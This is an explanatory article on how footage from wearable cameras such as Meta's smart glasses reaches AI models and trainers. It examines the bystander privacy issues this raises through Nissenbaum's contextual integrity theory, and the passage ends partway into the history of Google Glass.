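# Bystander consent and data governance when wearable cameras supply AI training data

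## How footage from wearable cameras reaches AI models

Smart glasses are spectacles with a built-in camera, microphones, speakers and a wireless link to a phone. Recent versions also give access to an AI assistant. The wearer asks a question aloud, the camera photographs whatever is in front of them, and an AI model on a company's server generates an answer, which the speakers play. Wearable cameras also include police bodycams.

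A bystander is anyone other than the wearer whose image, voice or situation a wearable camera captures, including friends and passers-by. Unlike the wearer, bystanders did not choose the device or accept its terms. Some of the captured material goes to AI companies, where contractors may view it and it may help train later models. Regulators, courts and manufacturers disagree about whether this is acceptable and what anyone would have to tell or ask bystanders beforehand.

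Meta sells the best-known camera glasses, under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. TokenFeed, a news digest, puts sales of Meta-powered glasses at seven million in 2025 and reports a target of ten million for the second half of 2026. Both numbers are second-hand and give only a rough indication of scale. Xiaomi and Alibaba began selling camera glasses in China in 2025. Google announced that year that it was developing glasses with Samsung and two eyewear brands, and Snap announced a consumer pair for 2026. Nearly all the public evidence about where the footage goes concerns Meta, however, and may not apply to other companies' glasses.

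People seem more open to using smart glasses than to being recorded by them. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry association, cites a representative survey in which 43 percent of people aged 16 and over had used smart glasses or would like to. In the same survey, 76 percent did not want others to record them with such glasses.

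### A question in a café

For example, a person wearing camera glasses might be talking with a friend in a café. The menu is in a foreign language, so the wearer looks at it and asks the glasses what one of the dishes is. A stranger and a small child are sitting at the next table, in view and within earshot. The friend may know what the glasses can do, but the stranger probably hasn't noticed them, and the child is too young to have an opinion about them.

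The best outside evidence on what happens next comes from a 53-page report on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, published on 10 September 2026 by Hamburg's data protection authority, the German regulator responsible for Meta's services. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, the authority's staff tested a first-generation pair in a lab, intercepted the companion phone app's traffic and filed data access requests to see what Meta logs. They also took the frame apart and found a 12-megapixel wide-angle camera, five microphones and 32 gigabytes of memory. Because the lens is wide-angle, a wearer who points it at a menu also captures much of the surroundings. In a compendium on smart glasses, the G7 DPAs (2026), the data protection authorities of seven large economies, add that such devices do more than take photographs because they combine data from different sources, a technique called "sensor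 fusion".

Capture begins with a trigger, and this step is well documented. The wake phrase, "Hey Meta" or "OK Meta", rarely worked for anyone but the wearer, which the Hamburg report attributes to the directional placement of the microphones. Similar-sounding words, such as "metamorphosis", caused rare false starts, which the system could usually detect and stop. So somebody at the next table can't easily set the assistant off, and the conversation between the two friends will seldom do so by accident. This counts in the manufacturer's favour, because on the current glasses the wearer normally decides when the assistant captures images and sound. Bystanders get little sign of that decision. *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that during a question to the assistant, the recording light glows weakly on the first generation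 and stays dark on the second.

The picture then goes to the phone. When a hospital asked about the glasses, Thuringia's data protection authority (TLfDI) described two possible routes from there in *Anfrage zur datenschutzrechtlichen Zulässigkeit von Smart Glasses im Krankenhausdienst* (2026). Photos, videos and voice messages can stay on the phone or pass through it directly to Meta, where an AI or a web service processes them. A question to the assistant takes the second route.

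It is harder to determine exactly what data leaves the phone. The Hamburg investigators found most of the app's traffic encrypted. They could read one diagnostic channel, which sent the device model, software versions and a persistent device identifier every time the app synced. They couldn't read the memory chip in the glasses either. Encryption is good security practice, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the app sends. Nobody outside Meta knows how many frames are uploaded with one question about a dish, or how many seconds of the stranger's conversation go with them.

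On the server, the model takes the picture and the question and returns text, which the glasses read aloud. The Hamburg investigators could see an interaction log that recorded every voice command with a time stamp as it moved through the states LISTENING, PROCESSING, FINISHED_PROCESSING and INACTIVE. A field named AssistantResponse held the text of the answer. For the question about the menu, that field would contain the name of a dish. If the wearer had asked what was going on at the next table, it might well contain a written description of the child, with the time attached. The wearer's queries also appear in the app's chat history and voice activity log, which the wearer has to clear separately.

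### Three uses of one picture

No model has yet been trained on the café footage. Bitkom, an industry association, stresses in its guide that a camera that processes a scene to perform some function does not necessarily record it, and that the law should treat capture, processing and storage separately. The association has an obvious interest in that argument, but the distinction is sound. For AI, processing must be divided further, because a company can process the same picture in two very different ways.

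The first case involves no AI company. The wearer takes a photo of the friend and leaves it in the phone's gallery. The stranger and the child may be in the background, as in any holiday photo.

Conditioning use is what happened with the menu. The company gives the footage to a model as input, or as stored memory for later answers, and the model itself stays as it was. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the very large set of numbers that training has fixed), $x$ for the picture and $q$ for the question, then the answer is

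$$a = f_\theta(x, q)$$

and $\theta$ is the same afterwards as before. If the glasses kept the picture so that the wearer could ask next week what the dish was called, that would still be conditioning use. The model would simply get the picture again as input.

Training use changes $\theta$. Someone, or another model, supplies the output $y$ that the model ought to have given. A loss function $L$ measures how far the actual output fell short, and the training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the shortfall:

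$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x, q),\, y\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the model mistook the café's soup for a stew, training on the picture with a corrected label would make that error a little less likely for every later user. Training use, as the term is used here, also includes the labelling and testing that training requires, so it usually involves people looking at the material.

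One picture can be used both to answer the wearer's question and to train a model. The wearer sees the first use because it produces the answer, but training can happen weeks later, and nobody in the café where the picture was taken would notice.

### What Meta's terms allow

According to a Q&A about the glasses hosted by the retailer Sunglass Hut, Meta does not use photos and videos stored on the wearer's phone to develop or improve its AI, including those taken by voice command. Once a wearer shares a picture with Meta AI, a cloud service or another company's product, the policies of that product apply. PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025) reports that a Meta spokesperson made the same distinction.

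When wearers ask the assistant about a scene, they send that scene to Meta AI. On 29 April 2025, Meta emailed owners of its glasses to say it was turning on AI features by default, including "Meta AI with camera". In Europe, Meta uses wearers' content and voice interactions with the assistant for training unless they object, according to PPC Land's account of the Hamburg data protection authority's findings. This opt-out arrangement does not require wearers to agree first. Meta announced the policy in April 2025 and began training on European users' public content on 27 May. *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the Hamburg authority doubts Meta generally has a legal basis for this training when it involves the glasses.

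The wearer can object through a setting. Third parties can also object, but PPC Land describes their route as considerably more cumbersome and not retroactive. The stranger in the café would have to find out that the picture exists, work out which company has it, and object before Meta used it. The child is in an even weaker position. The passages on children in Meta's supplemental privacy policy for its devices deal with parents who create a Meta account for a child, not with children who happen to sit next to someone else's glasses.

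Meta has also passed some of the work of protecting bystanders to the wearer. Tom's Guide's *Meta won’t answer whether it’s smart glasses are using the images* quotes a version of the Meta AI terms under which users agree not to upload images that they know to contain residents of Illinois or Texas, unless they are legally entitled to consent for those people. If the café were in Chicago, the clause, read literally, would forbid the wearer to ask about a scene with the friend in it, because the wearer knows where the friend lives, but would allow the same question if only the stranger were in view, because the wearer doesn't know where the stranger lives.

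### The reviewers in Nairobi

A person or an automated system must select images before they can be used for training, and this is the least documented step in the process. According to the Hamburg report, "Flywheel data" is Meta's internal term for material from wearers who have not opted out. Public accounts do not establish what share of this material reaches reviewers or what criteria are used to select it.

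On 27 February 2026, two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published an investigation into the review of footage from Meta's smart glasses, working with the Kenya-based freelance journalist Naipanoi Lepapa. Their sources were workers at Sama, a Kenyan outsourcing firm that Meta had hired to label data. Svenska Dagbladet's *Meta’s AI smart glasses and data privacy concerns* describes how annotators in Nairobi draw boxes around flower pots and traffic signs, trace contours, and name the objects on their screens.

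The footage showed people as well as objects. WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (2026) lists what workers said they had seen, including people undressing, using the bathroom, having sex and entering credit card details. One worker quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the people in the videos had no idea, saying "if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

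Meta acknowledged that contractors sometimes review such material to improve the product and said that it filters the data first to protect people's privacy, according to *ICO writes to Meta over 'concerning' AI smart glasses report*. The newspapers' sources said the filters can fail. Both accounts agree that human review happens, but its frequency is in dispute. The workers could describe only what they saw on their own screens, so nobody can calculate from their accounts how often an intimate scene, or a stranger's face in a café, gets past the filter.

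It is also unclear how videos of this kind reached Nairobi if Meta doesn't take them from the phone's gallery. Few people would ask an assistant for help while undressing, so some wearers may have shared videos with Meta AI or a cloud service without thinking about who might watch them, or a session with the assistant may have run longer than the wearer realised. Accidental wake-ups seem less likely, because the Hamburg investigators could rarely provoke one. The press accounts don't help much, because they describe the wearer's choice in incompatible ways. Fortune attributes the footage to users who "opt into" sharing data for training, while WeeTracker relays the newspapers' claim that wearers cannot disable the AI feature behind the collection. The accounts may partly disagree because they refer to different choices, since a wearer could be free to refuse training but still unable to use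 the assistant without sending pictures to Meta. For Europe, the Hamburg description of an opt-out deserves the most weight because the authority tested the app and its settings itself, but it doesn't settle what American wearers agreed to.

The political reaction was quick. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote to Meta to ask about its compliance with British data protection law. Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches* reports that members of the European Parliament pressed the European Commission about the transfer of Europeans' data to Kenya. A federal lawsuit followed in the United States, and in November a German consumer organisation also went to court over the glasses, according to *Smart Glasses* (Bergt, 2026).

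Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, according to BBC reporting relayed in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The workers who had spoken up lost the work as a result. The timing may suggest that Meta punished the firm because its workers spoke out, but it can't establish that alone, since a company might equally drop a contractor because confidential material had leaked. The end of one contract is also not evidence that human review has ended.

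### From labels to parameters

If the café picture reached this stage, an annotator might outline the cups, the menu and the high chair, and confirm or correct the name of the dish. The picture and its labels would then join many others in a training set, and each pass of the training program would use them to adjust the model's parameters slightly. Companies can also get such footage by paying people to wear cameras, in which case the wearer at least knows what the recording is for.

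There is no public documentation of which Meta models train on data from the glasses, or how much of their training data comes from them. People in the café cannot find out whether this picture was used. One image among millions normally changes a model's parameters very little, and the model retains mostly general patterns, such as what soup looks like or how menus are laid out. But models sometimes memorise individual examples. PPC Land notes that the Hamburg authority relied on a 2024 opinion on this point from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities. The Board considers that personal data can become embedded in a model's parameters and that users can extract it in some circumstances. If the stranger's face is embedded this way, it is not stored there as a separate file that someone could find and remove.

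### When the camera never stops

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta had built prototype glasses that record without waiting for the wearer to ask a question. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Meta tests always-on AI glasses that capture your entire day*, the glasses have a "super sensing" mode that records audio constantly and takes a photo every few seconds, so that the wearer can later ask an AI to recall anything seen or heard. This is continuous capture, sensing that runs for long stretches without a separate decision to record each moment. TokenFeed mentions reminders about forgotten keys or a missing ingredient for dinner as possible uses, and someone with a failing memory might value the feature far more.

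The change would be large. According to Meta's product page, the second-generation glasses can store more than 1,000 photos or more than 100 videos of 30 seconds, about 50 minutes of video. At one photo every five seconds, an hour in the café would produce 720 photos. At full size, the total would reach 1,000 in under an hour and a half, so a device that ran all day would have to shrink its photos, discard them or keep sending them elsewhere.

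Super sensing would remove the trigger, the first step on the clip's route. With the current glasses, the stranger and the child are recorded if they happen to be in view when the wearer asks about the soup. With super sensing, they would be recorded when they sit down, along with everything the friend says over lunch, and the wearer would make no choice about any of it after putting the glasses on. Most of the material would be used for conditioning, as a store of memories for the assistant to search. A larger store would also contain more bystander footage that a later policy change could make available for training.

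According to MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026), Meta executives do not want the recording light to come on in this mode. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, notes that the report appeared in the same week Meta announced an update against covert recording with its existing glasses. The new glasses are still a prototype, and The Decoder cautions that the plans could change. TokenFeed reports that Meta is also working on an AI pendant, with internal tests due in spring 2027. The pendant may have a camera.

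## Contextual integrity: does AI use of the footage break a norm?

People who sit down in a café accept that others will see them and overhear some of what they say. They would probably object if someone at the next table wrote it all down and sent it to a company. A picture that smart glasses send to an AI model falls somewhere between these two cases, and a picture later used to train a model may fall somewhere else. Deciding whether either use wrongs the bystander requires an account of what people accept when they let themselves be seen.

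Helen Nissenbaum, now a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, developed contextual integrity because older theories of privacy had little to offer people who are watched in public. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) considers cases such as closed-circuit television and shopper cards. It draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of separate "spheres of justice" and concludes that public surveillance is an injustice, and even a form of tyranny. Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2009) gave the first comprehensive version of the theory. Rule (2019) criticizes the theory in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* but grants that it has won "extraordinary attention". *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) restates the theory and examines how well it copes with machine learning.

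### The five parameters of a flow

On this account, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is the passage of information from one party to another, and Nissenbaum sees nothing wrong with flows as such. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its context. Contexts are areas of social life, such as healthcare, education or voting, each with its own roles, activities and purposes. They are not the same as places. Two doctors talking in a hospital corridor are acting within healthcare when they discuss a patient, but not when they discuss football.

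The context in the café is roughly eating out in company. The roles include guest, friend and waiter, and the purposes include relaxed conversation as well as food. Nissenbaum contrasts a court of law, where norms regulate behaviour in detail, with social events, where they may be quite unspecific. A café's norms are loose, closer to those of a social event, so the stranger's case is harder to argue than a patient's would be.

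A complete norm has five parameters:

- The subject is the person whom the information is about.
- The sender passes the information on.
- The recipient gets it.
- The type of information might be a diagnosis, a salary or a face.
- The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient.

Subject, sender and recipient are roles, so it matters whether a recipient is a doctor, who has training and duties that other recipients lack. The transmission principle is the least familiar parameter. Extracts from the 2009 book, on a site run by the US university networking consortium Internet2, list confidentiality, reciprocity, entitlement, need, compulsion, notice, consent and sale among the possible principles.

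Changing one parameter can make an acceptable information flow unacceptable. *6.6.3 Privacy*, a section of the social research book *Bit by Bit*, compares a doctor sharing a patient's records with another doctor, which many patients would not mind, to a doctor selling the same records to a marketing company.

### Secrecy and control

Two older definitions of privacy apply differently to the café. Shmatikov quotes both in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of lecture slides on the 2004 article. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison defines privacy as a limit on other people's access to a person, while Charles Fried defines it as the control people have over information about themselves.

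If privacy means limited access or secrecy, the stranger gave up most of it by sitting in plain view. Nissenbaum also objects that this definition makes privacy an obstacle to nearly everything useful, since medicine, friendship and commerce all require people to share information. Under contextual integrity, a patient who tells a doctor about a symptom gives up no privacy.

If privacy means control, the stranger in the café seems to need a veto over every glance, which nobody wants. A click on "agree" could also legitimise almost anything. Nissenbaum calls the usual regime of notice and choice procedural, because it approves any practice as long as people are notified and can refuse. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer privacy policies cannot fix this, because people cannot grasp all the relevant facts when they agree. The regime also leaves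 out the stranger, who is never asked to agree.

Consent is one of many transmission principles in the theory, so Nissenbaum could approve a flow without the subject's consent or reject one despite it. Nissenbaum (2007) offers the theory as a model for evaluating transfers of information, not as a full definition of privacy, so it hardly applies to a guest who simply stares.

### From a breach to a verdict

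To apply the test, an evaluator describes a new practice as a series of information flows, identifies the context and the parameters of each flow, and compares the flows with the norms people already follow. A flow that departs from those norms is a prima facie violation, which further argument may still excuse.

Almost every invention would fail this first part of the test, which Nissenbaum concedes is inherently conservative. She therefore adds a second step, which compares the new flow with the old practice to judge whether it is morally better. The comparison has three layers: the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the context itself. For example, doctors must report certain infectious diseases to public health officials. This departs from confidentiality, and some patients dislike it, but it serves the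 purposes of healthcare. Selling diagnoses to advertisers would work against those purposes, because patients who feared it might lie to their doctors or stay away.

Nissenbaum favors the established norm by default because she presumes that it reflects a settled compromise among many interests. She admits that critical theorists may call this naive, because powerful people also entrench the practices that suit them. By 2019 she had relaxed the procedure for technologies that have no earlier practice worth comparing them with. In those cases, the evaluator can map the information flows and go straight to the three layers.

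Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, with Nissenbaum as a co-author, translated part of the theory into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened and what must happen later. Positive norms describe transmissions that a context allows, and negative norms describe conditions that a transmission must meet. Suppose $p_1$ sends $p_2$ a message $m$ that contains information of type $t$ about person $q$. In simplified form, the sending complies if

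$$\mathrm{send}(p_1,p_2,m)\land\mathrm{contains}(m,q,t)\;\rightarrow\;\Big(\bigvee_i \varphi_i^{+}\Big)\land\Big(\bigwedge_j \varphi_j^{-}\Big)$$

At least one positive norm $\varphi^{+}$ must permit the message, and the message must satisfy every negative norm $\varphi^{-}$. A negative norm for the café might forbid the wearer to pass on the friend's remarks about an illness unless the friend has already agreed. Barth and colleagues could express notions of privacy from US health, children's and financial privacy law in this way. Standard procedures can check compliance once someone has supplied the norms.

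The five parameters also don't directly cover what a recipient does with information after getting it. Anupam Datta, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, urged Nissenbaum to add "use" as a sixth parameter, and in 2019 she wrote that she was increasingly persuaded. The gap matters for smart glasses because Meta can use a picture to answer a question and later train a model on the same copy.

### Five flows from one café table

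The table lists five flows of the stranger's image. The entries are an interpretation of café norms and of Meta's arrangements in Europe, where the company trains on material unless the wearer objects. Nobody outside the company can confirm that a particular picture goes through all five.

| Flow | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
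| Glance | Stranger | Stranger, by sitting in view | Wearer, as a fellow guest | Appearance, a few overheard words | Reciprocity: each can see the other | Starting point |
| Phone photo | Stranger | Stranger, by sitting in view | Wearer, as a photographer | Lasting image | Visible gesture; wearer keeps the photo privately | Recipient's role, type, principle |
| AI query | Stranger | Wearer | Meta, as provider of the assistant | Image, perhaps sound and a written description | Wearer's request, under Meta's terms | Sender, recipient, type, principle |
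| Human review | Stranger | Meta | A contractor's annotators | Image with labels | Paid work for Meta; wearer has not opted out | Sender, recipient, type, principle |
| Training use | Stranger | The contractor, returning labelled images | Meta, as developer of models | Labelled image, then small changes to a model's parameters | Meta's own purposes; wearer has not opted out | Sender, recipient, type, principle |

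The photo already differs from the glance because it lasts and the stranger cannot look back at whoever sees it later. Raising a phone gives the stranger a chance to turn away or complain. The AI query is the largest break, because from then on the stranger is no longer the sender and every transmission principle depends on a choice by the wearer or Meta. Training use also changes the purpose from serving the wearer to serving the company.

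### The argument against training use

The case against training models on bystanders' footage has four premises:

1. Norms govern what people may do with the sight and sound of others in public.
2. Training use changes who receives the information and on what terms.
3. A change of that kind is a breach on its face.
4. The benefits of training use do not outweigh the breach.

If all four hold, companies that train on such footage violate contextual integrity. The first three are fairly secure, though more so for what people say than for how they look. Reasonable people are most likely to disagree about the fourth.

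### "Nobody has privacy in public"

A manufacturer could answer the first premise by arguing that the stranger chose to sit where anyone could look, so the camera records only what was already visible.

Nissenbaum had been arguing against this since the late 1990s; Nissenbaum (1998) refers to an article from the previous year that introduced the idea of privacy in public. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that under the theory every area of life has norms of information flow, even a walk through a public park. Norms of appropriateness concern what it is fitting to reveal or find out in a setting, and norms of distribution concern what may be passed on. Guests in a café follow both kinds when they avoid staring and don't repeat a stranger's conversation to that stranger's employer.

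Nissenbaum (2019) gives several cases in which saying "anyone could see it" ignores a difference in how people are observed. Ten people who each notice a shopper's trolley on ten occasions learn much less than one party that records it every time. A video camera in a street removes reciprocity, because the people it films can no longer see who is watching them. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, find the same mistake in how OpenAI and the face recognition company Clearview AI defend collecting "publicly available" data. The phrase describes only the type of information, which is one of the five parameters of contextual integrity.

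The café guest has a stronger complaint than most people whose data ends up in a training set. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) points out that nobody consented to AI training on the public web pages that developers use. But the guest published nothing, whereas many of the people whose data appears on those pages had at least posted something.

An appeal to the law does not support the objection either. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, note that photographing someone on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy.

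A narrower version of the objection has some force, because cafés can have norms that don't cover this case. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that some flows have no settled norm, which makes their appropriateness indeterminate. Cafés have no custom about training data, but a norm can apply to a technology without mentioning it. "Don't pass on what you overhear" covers any recipient, including a company. An equally firm rule about images of people is harder to find, since guests have long appeared in the background of other people's photos. The first premise is therefore strong for conversation and for what the friend says in confidence, and weaker for a stranger's face in the background.

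### "No human sees it, and the parameters are about nobody"

Two technical replies challenge the second premise. The first is that a training program processes the picture without any person looking at it. This is false for material that goes to annotators, as the workers in Nairobi made clear. It may be true for material that another model labels, and that does reduce the harm, because much of the embarrassment in a privacy violation depends on somebody watching. Under the theory, though, information has still flowed, because the company receives it as soon as it holds the recording in a particular role. If a café recorded every conversation and promised never to listen, its guests would probably still choose their words differently.

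The other reply is that training turns the picture into tiny adjustments of the model's parameters, $\theta$, and those adjustments ordinarily encode what soup looks like and nothing about the stranger. If the information has no subject, it isn't personal information, and contextual integrity doesn't apply.

This reply is largely right about the finished model, except when a model memorises an example. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) makes the broader claim that training a public language model on data never meant to be that public already violates the expectations attached to the data. That seems too strong for a café picture if the model reveals nothing about it. But the reply leaves out the steps before training, when someone has to select the picture, keep it, perhaps label it, and put it in a training set. The picture plainly shows the stranger throughout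 these steps.

Nissenbaum's metaphor of the "data food chain" helps to distinguish the two stages. Companies derive higher-order data from lower-order data, as when a shop infers a pregnancy from purchases of toiletries and vitamins. She argues that the norms for data at one level don't automatically apply to data above or below it, so each derived flow needs its own evaluation. Bystanders therefore can't assume that the café's norms also govern a model trained on the footage, and a company can't defend everything it derives from a picture by saying that the picture was harmless. The objection to training use applies mainly to copying and keeping recognisable footage, so a company would avoid most of it by removing bystanders before the picture leaves the glasses.

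Under Nissenbaum's framework, training gives the picture a new recipient even though Meta already has it from answering the wearer's question, because the framework identifies recipients by role. Meta acts as a service provider when it answers the question and as a developer when it improves its own products. Similarly, a doctor who also writes novels receives a patient's story only as a doctor. Someone who finds this distinction too convenient can adopt Datta's "use" parameter instead. On either approach the terms have changed, because the wearer asked for an answer and the company kept the picture for another purpose.

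### "Norms adapt to technology"

The third premise follows almost directly from the definition of a prima facie violation, so critics have to challenge the norm. People got used to cameras in phones and on street corners, and perhaps they will get used to this too.

*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) turns this possibility into a criticism of the theory itself. If appropriate flows are simply those that people have come to expect, the theory cannot count any practice that has become normal as a violation. The paper's example is posting videos online, which seemed harmless until generative models could turn old videos into deepfake pornography. For smart glasses, the worry would be that once enough people wore them, being recorded in a café would be normal and so no longer a violation, even if no bystander had ever accepted it.

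The criticism applies to the first step of the test but not to the second, where an established norm can also be judged wrong. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu describe the analysis as working from a snapshot of constantly changing norms, followed by the moral evaluation. Still, the timing of the snapshot matters a great deal, because norms established by then get the benefit of the doubt.

So far the norm does not seem to have changed. People can only come to accept a practice they know about. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of camera glasses, reports that the devices look like ordinary eyewear and that bystanders lack the cues to interpret or contest recording. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of acceptance, and the German survey that Bitkom cites is evidence against it.

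### What the benefits have to justify

The fourth premise depends on Nissenbaum's three layers, which here are interests, fairness and the purposes of the café. Meta gains a better product and wearers gain better answers, while bystanders risk exposure and get nothing in particular in return, although some will be wearers one day. On fairness, the arrangement lets one person decide for everyone in view, including the child. As for the café's purposes, guests who suspect that companies collect their conversation may talk more guardedly, as patients do when they distrust a clinic. This is a prediction, and a single picture would be unlikely to have that effect, but a practice involving millions of devices might.

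The best general defence of training use is that these harms are small for each bystander, while the gains reach every user of the model. This would be persuasive if companies had no other way to get the same improvement, but they often do. A model can learn the difference between soup and stew without seeing a stranger's face. Companies can blur people, pay participants to record staged scenes, or use footage in which everyone has agreed. These methods cost more, but it is reasonable to expect a large company to pay more to avoid a breach. They work less well when the model must learn from the people in the footage, for instance to guide someone through a crowded station.

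### Blind wearers

A blind guest has a much stronger claim to use camera glasses than a guest who cannot read the menu's language. The glasses might let a blind guest read the menu, find a free chair and notice that their friend has arrived, all without asking for help. That independence deserves more weight than convenience. It also serves the café's purposes, which include letting everybody take part in an ordinary lunch.

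Reciprocity also works differently here, because sighted guests can see the blind guest, who cannot see them. An assistant that describes the room gives the blind wearer some of the information that everyone else at lunch already has. Describing who is sitting nearby, in about as much detail as a glance would provide, therefore comes closer to restoring the norm than to breaking it. The argument doesn't apply to a stored record, since sighted guests don't get one either.

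Nearly all of this supports conditioning use, where the model uses the picture only to produce an answer. Support for training use is less direct. Blind people may take pictures that are off-centre, blurred or cut off at the edge, and a model trained only on carefully framed photos may fail on them. Footage from blind wearers could then be hard to replace, and excluding it to protect bystanders would leave a disadvantaged group with a worse product.

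That is a good reason for a programme in which blind wearers choose to contribute footage and the company obscures bystanders wherever the task allows. It is a good reason to train by default on every wearer's pictures only if those pictures also improve the answers blind people get, and outsiders cannot tell whether they do. Until a company shows such a benefit, the fourth premise holds against default training on everyone's footage. It probably does not hold against a narrow assistive programme.

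### Answering, remembering and recording all day

Conditioning use also breaches the café's norms on its face, because a company receives a picture of the stranger that would normally have stayed with a fellow guest. But it is much easier to justify at the second step. The wearer gets an immediate answer, which often helps with what people come to the café to do, and if the company then deletes the picture, little remains that could hurt anyone. Asking about a dish is a bit like reading the menu over the phone to a friend who speaks the language, while other guests talk in the background. For a single question, with prompt deletion and no other use, the benefits plausibly outweigh the breach even when the wearer can see well.

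Stored memory changes that judgement. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies contextual integrity to AI systems that remember earlier sessions and identifies a problem it calls contextual migration. For example, a user mentions something while seeking health advice, and the system later uses it when drafting an email to a colleague, even though it had legitimate access to the information when the user first shared it.

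With glasses, the information may be about someone other than the wearer. Suppose the friend mentions a miscarriage over lunch, and a month later the assistant helps the wearer write to a mutual colleague and suggests a kind word about it. Although no training has taken place, this is worse for the friend than almost anything that training on the same lunch would be likely to cause, because the information reaches someone who knows her, with her name attached. Conditioning use is therefore not always milder than training. If the assistant's memory kept lunch with friends separate from work, much of the problem would go away, but the designer would have to build that separation in.

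Continuous capture, as in Meta's "super sensing" prototype, is the hardest case to defend. The wearer's need cannot justify each information flow as it can when they ask about the menu, because no question prompts it. The type of information also changes, since a month of recorded lunches shows who meets whom, how often, and in what mood, rather than the impression a glance would leave.

Nissenbaum uses the term "data primitives" for signals such as clicks, coordinates and sensor readings that mean nothing to people until someone interprets them. She treats them as a serious difficulty for her own theory, because norms attach to meaningful things such as a shopping order or a hospital visit. For example, no norm applies to a single sound level recorded at 1:14 p.m., but combined with a few thousand other readings, it may show that two people had an argument. Nissenbaum responds by putting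 the burden of proof on whoever processes the data. That seems right for continuous capture, since bystanders have no way of knowing what a company could later infer.

Some wearers could meet that burden. A person with early dementia might rely on such a record to get through the day, and a spouse and regular visitors could learn about it and agree. If the material stayed on a device under that person's control, the glasses might well pass the second step. But helping a wearer find forgotten keys would not justify making the same record of strangers in a café without a recording light and storing it on a company's servers.

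### Leaving the judgement to a model

Glasses that record all day would create far more information flows than a wearer could judge one at a time. An obvious solution is to have the glasses' AI assistant decide what it may store or repeat, and researchers have begun to use contextual integrity to test whether language models can do this.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine such projects, five on chatbots and four on agents that carry out tasks. Seven of the nine specified all five parameters. But all nine used laws, policies or people's stated preferences as stand-ins for norms, and none carried out the second step, the moral evaluation of a flow that breaks a norm. The models were also unreliable, because their answers about whether a flow was appropriate varied when researchers paraphrased the question or reordered the answer scale.

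Research on human subjects has a similar gap. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) finds that studies of people's attitudes to technology mostly use quantitative methods to identify appropriate information flows and rarely apply the full framework to evaluate them. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls contextual integrity "a distant ideal" for language models, partly because social norms are hard to define.

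In the café, an assistant that took the shortcut of following the law might allow any legal photo. One that followed a survey would adopt the majority's preferences, which might be wrong for the friend with something confidential to say. Or a developer might train the glasses to recognise a "private conversation" from low voices and people leaning together, and the glasses could then miss two people discussing a divorce at full volume. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this kind of error conceptual overfitting, which means forcing a complex idea to fit whatever data are easy to collect.

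A crude filter may still be better than none, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu see some use in the existing work. They want researchers to describe it modestly, as data minimisation or a compliance check, and to let people deliberate over disputed norms.

Deliberation would be harder in a courtroom. *Trojan Horse*, an article that discusses the theory alongside American privacy law, notes that the theory promised more nuance than a simple split between private and public, and could explain why people keep privacy interests in public. That nuance might work against the stranger in a lawsuit over the café picture, because the two sides could dispute every cell in a row of the table and Meta could more easily afford the expert witnesses.

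## Google Glass and later evidence on what bystanders expect

Applying contextual integrity to smart glasses requires knowing what bystanders expect. The evidence starts with Google Glass, a wearable computer that Google tried to sell between 2013 and 2015, and continues with a few interview studies and surveys. Nearly all of it concerns recording rather than what a company later does with the footage.

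### The Glass trial

Glass was a spectacle frame with a small display, a camera, a microphone and an internet connection. According to *A Window into the Soul* (2017), Google announced it in April 2012 and a year later released it to some members of the public as a trial. Google called these users Explorers. Firstpost's *Google Glass and privacy* reports that developers paid $1,500 for a pair.

As the trial approached, before most people could have met a wearer, the owners of some bars and strip clubs banned Glass, and an online campaign called Stop the Cyborgs urged others to do the same. Casinos and cinemas also turned wearers away, but they already had reasons to keep cameras out, such as preventing cheating and film piracy, so their bans are weak evidence of concern for bystanders.

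In May 2013 eight members of the US Congress wrote to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, to ask how Google would protect people who did not use Glass and whether it would limit what the device could reveal about another person (Parrish, *Congress Questions Larry Page Over Google Glass*). On 18 June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2013) and 36 counterparts from other jurisdictions sent Google eight questions, including what information it collected through Glass, how it intended to use that information, and whether they could test the device. They also complained that Google had not approached most of them to discuss any of this in detail.

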